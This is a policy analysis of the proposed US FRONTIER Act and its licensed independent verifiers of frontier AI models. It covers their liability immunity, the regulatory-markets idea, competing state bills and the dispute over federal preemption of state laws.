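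If an IVO's careless assessment let a model carry out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO, even if the carelessness was deliberate. By contrast, some of the PIP implant victims could recover money from TÜV Rheinland in France for negligence.

There is a decent argument for some immunity. An IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and face claims for billions after a disaster, so perhaps nobody would apply for a licence without immunity. But the bill could have capped an IVO's liability at, say, ten times its fee. That would have been affordable and given an insurer a reason to watch how carefully the IVO worked. The bill also bars IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything material but sets no fine for doing so, which leaves revocation as nearly the only penalty.

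The annual GAO report would at least give Congress an outside view of the verifiers, though its early editions may contain little. If the bill became law in July 2027 and the first licence followed six months after the rules were due, developers would have until about July 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first regular report might not arrive until January 2030.

### Regulatory markets and Fathom

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't revise them fast enough, while self-regulation leaves companies accountable to nobody. In their proposal, the government sets the outcomes and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators but can choose which.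 That choice gives the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods, and the government only has to check whether they achieve the outcomes.

The scheme works best when the government can measure the outcome. For refund agents, the government might require that no more than one wrongful refund in 10,000 gets through. Private regulators could try any method they liked. Within months, the government could count the wrongful refunds and withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the target, so lenient regulators wouldn't last long even if companies preferred them.

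Catastrophes don't produce numbers like that. An IVO might go ten years without a disaster whether its methods are poor or excellent. The Under Secretary would have to judge methods and plans instead of results, which requires the expertise that the case for regulatory markets assumes governments lack. The FRONTIER Act therefore applies regulatory markets to catastrophic risk, the danger that worries legislators most, even though these markets suit it less than any other kind.

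The bill's supporters include Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that has done much to promote IVOs to legislators. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of supportive statements, Freedman argues that fixed rules won't work for a technology that is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The immunity clause fits poorly with that accountability, because an IVO would answer to the government for its licence but hardly at all to the people harmed by a failure.

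### Other ways to regulate the verifiers

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

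Without licensing, evaluators could start work at once, and an administration couldn't silence a critical one by taking away its licence. This protection matters because under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, chooses the Under Secretary who decides on licences. But an unlicensed evaluator that always pleased its clients would risk only its reputation. Gujarat's certified auditors show that a licence alone wouldn't solve this problem. A licence is useful mainly because it gives someone the power to check an evaluator's work and stop it from doing more.

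California has considered two different approaches. SB 813, which Fathom backed, would in its original 2025 form have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the verifier, and a good report gives the developer no legal protection. This is the better choice, because developers have a strong incentive to choose a lenient certifier when its certificate would protect them in court.

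As introduced, AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and a way for the public to report misconduct. Enrolling is much less demanding than getting a licence, and it doesn't show that anyone has examined the auditor's methods. But a register would be cheap and could cover auditors of ordinary products, including the refund agent. California had not settled the matter when Stan wrote *California is deciding who may verify AI* in 2026.

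The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which covers the transparency and accountability of the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois, California and New York among the states that had enacted frontier AI laws, and described those laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, is now a year old, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements it affects AI governance elsewhere. Virginia has chosen to study independent verification before deciding whether to license verifiers.

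### The dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would override some state law on catastrophic risk, which has caused more conflict than the IVOs. The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that the same two sponsors released in June. That draft was 269 pages long and also covered workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

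The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed this part. The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of that risk, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws on fraud or privacy, and regulate how companies use AI, including how the retailer uses its refund agent. But the revision also removed the three-year limit, so the narrower ban would be permanent.

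The ban also covers more companies than the Act's own duties do. It protects any company that builds an AI model, including those far below the federal thresholds. A state couldn't require a developer that had spent $900 million to get an outside audit for catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require one either.

Timing is another weakness. The July text doesn't delay the ban, but it would give developers a year to publish their frameworks and probably two to hire an IVO. It isn't clear whether the word "new" would exempt existing state laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That easy change would remove the risk of a period with neither state nor federal rules.

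State schemes that put no duty on developers might survive. A register of auditors like the one in AB 1405 regulates the auditors, and a voluntary certificate imposes nothing on a developer that doesn't want one. States could then keep experimenting with certifying ordinary agents even if Congress took over supervising the largest models.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters give fairly practical reasons for backing the act. In statements collected by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wants some flaws fixed. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks outside evaluation could quickly build expertise beyond the executive branch and reveal how developers use their own models. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes that the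 act concentrates on a handful of companies and lets oversight change with the technology. In a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, says he prefers uniform standards to separate state rules.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the revised July bill, according to Capitol Releases. OpenAI also supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support is useful evidence that the largest developers could accept the duties, but weaker evidence that the duties are strict enough. A company facing several state laws also has its own reasons to want a federal one.

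The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) responded to the bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (ARI, 2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others wrote that under any federal law, government should set binding safety standards, independent audits should be compulsory, and states should be free to go beyond the federal rules (ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act meets the demand for audits fairly well. It only partly meets the demand for binding standards, because the government would set minimum requirements but each developer would write its own framework and each IVO its own methods. It fails to meet the demand on state rules in the three areas where it restricts the states.

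*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) raises an auditor's objection that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment and its supporting material for at least five years, but it doesn't require developers to record their safety tests and decisions as they happen. An IVO that arrived six months after a developer dismissed a warning might find only the developer's later account of why it did so. Attested logs of which tests ran on which model would take little work to add, and the Under Secretary could probably require them through the minimum requirements for frameworks.
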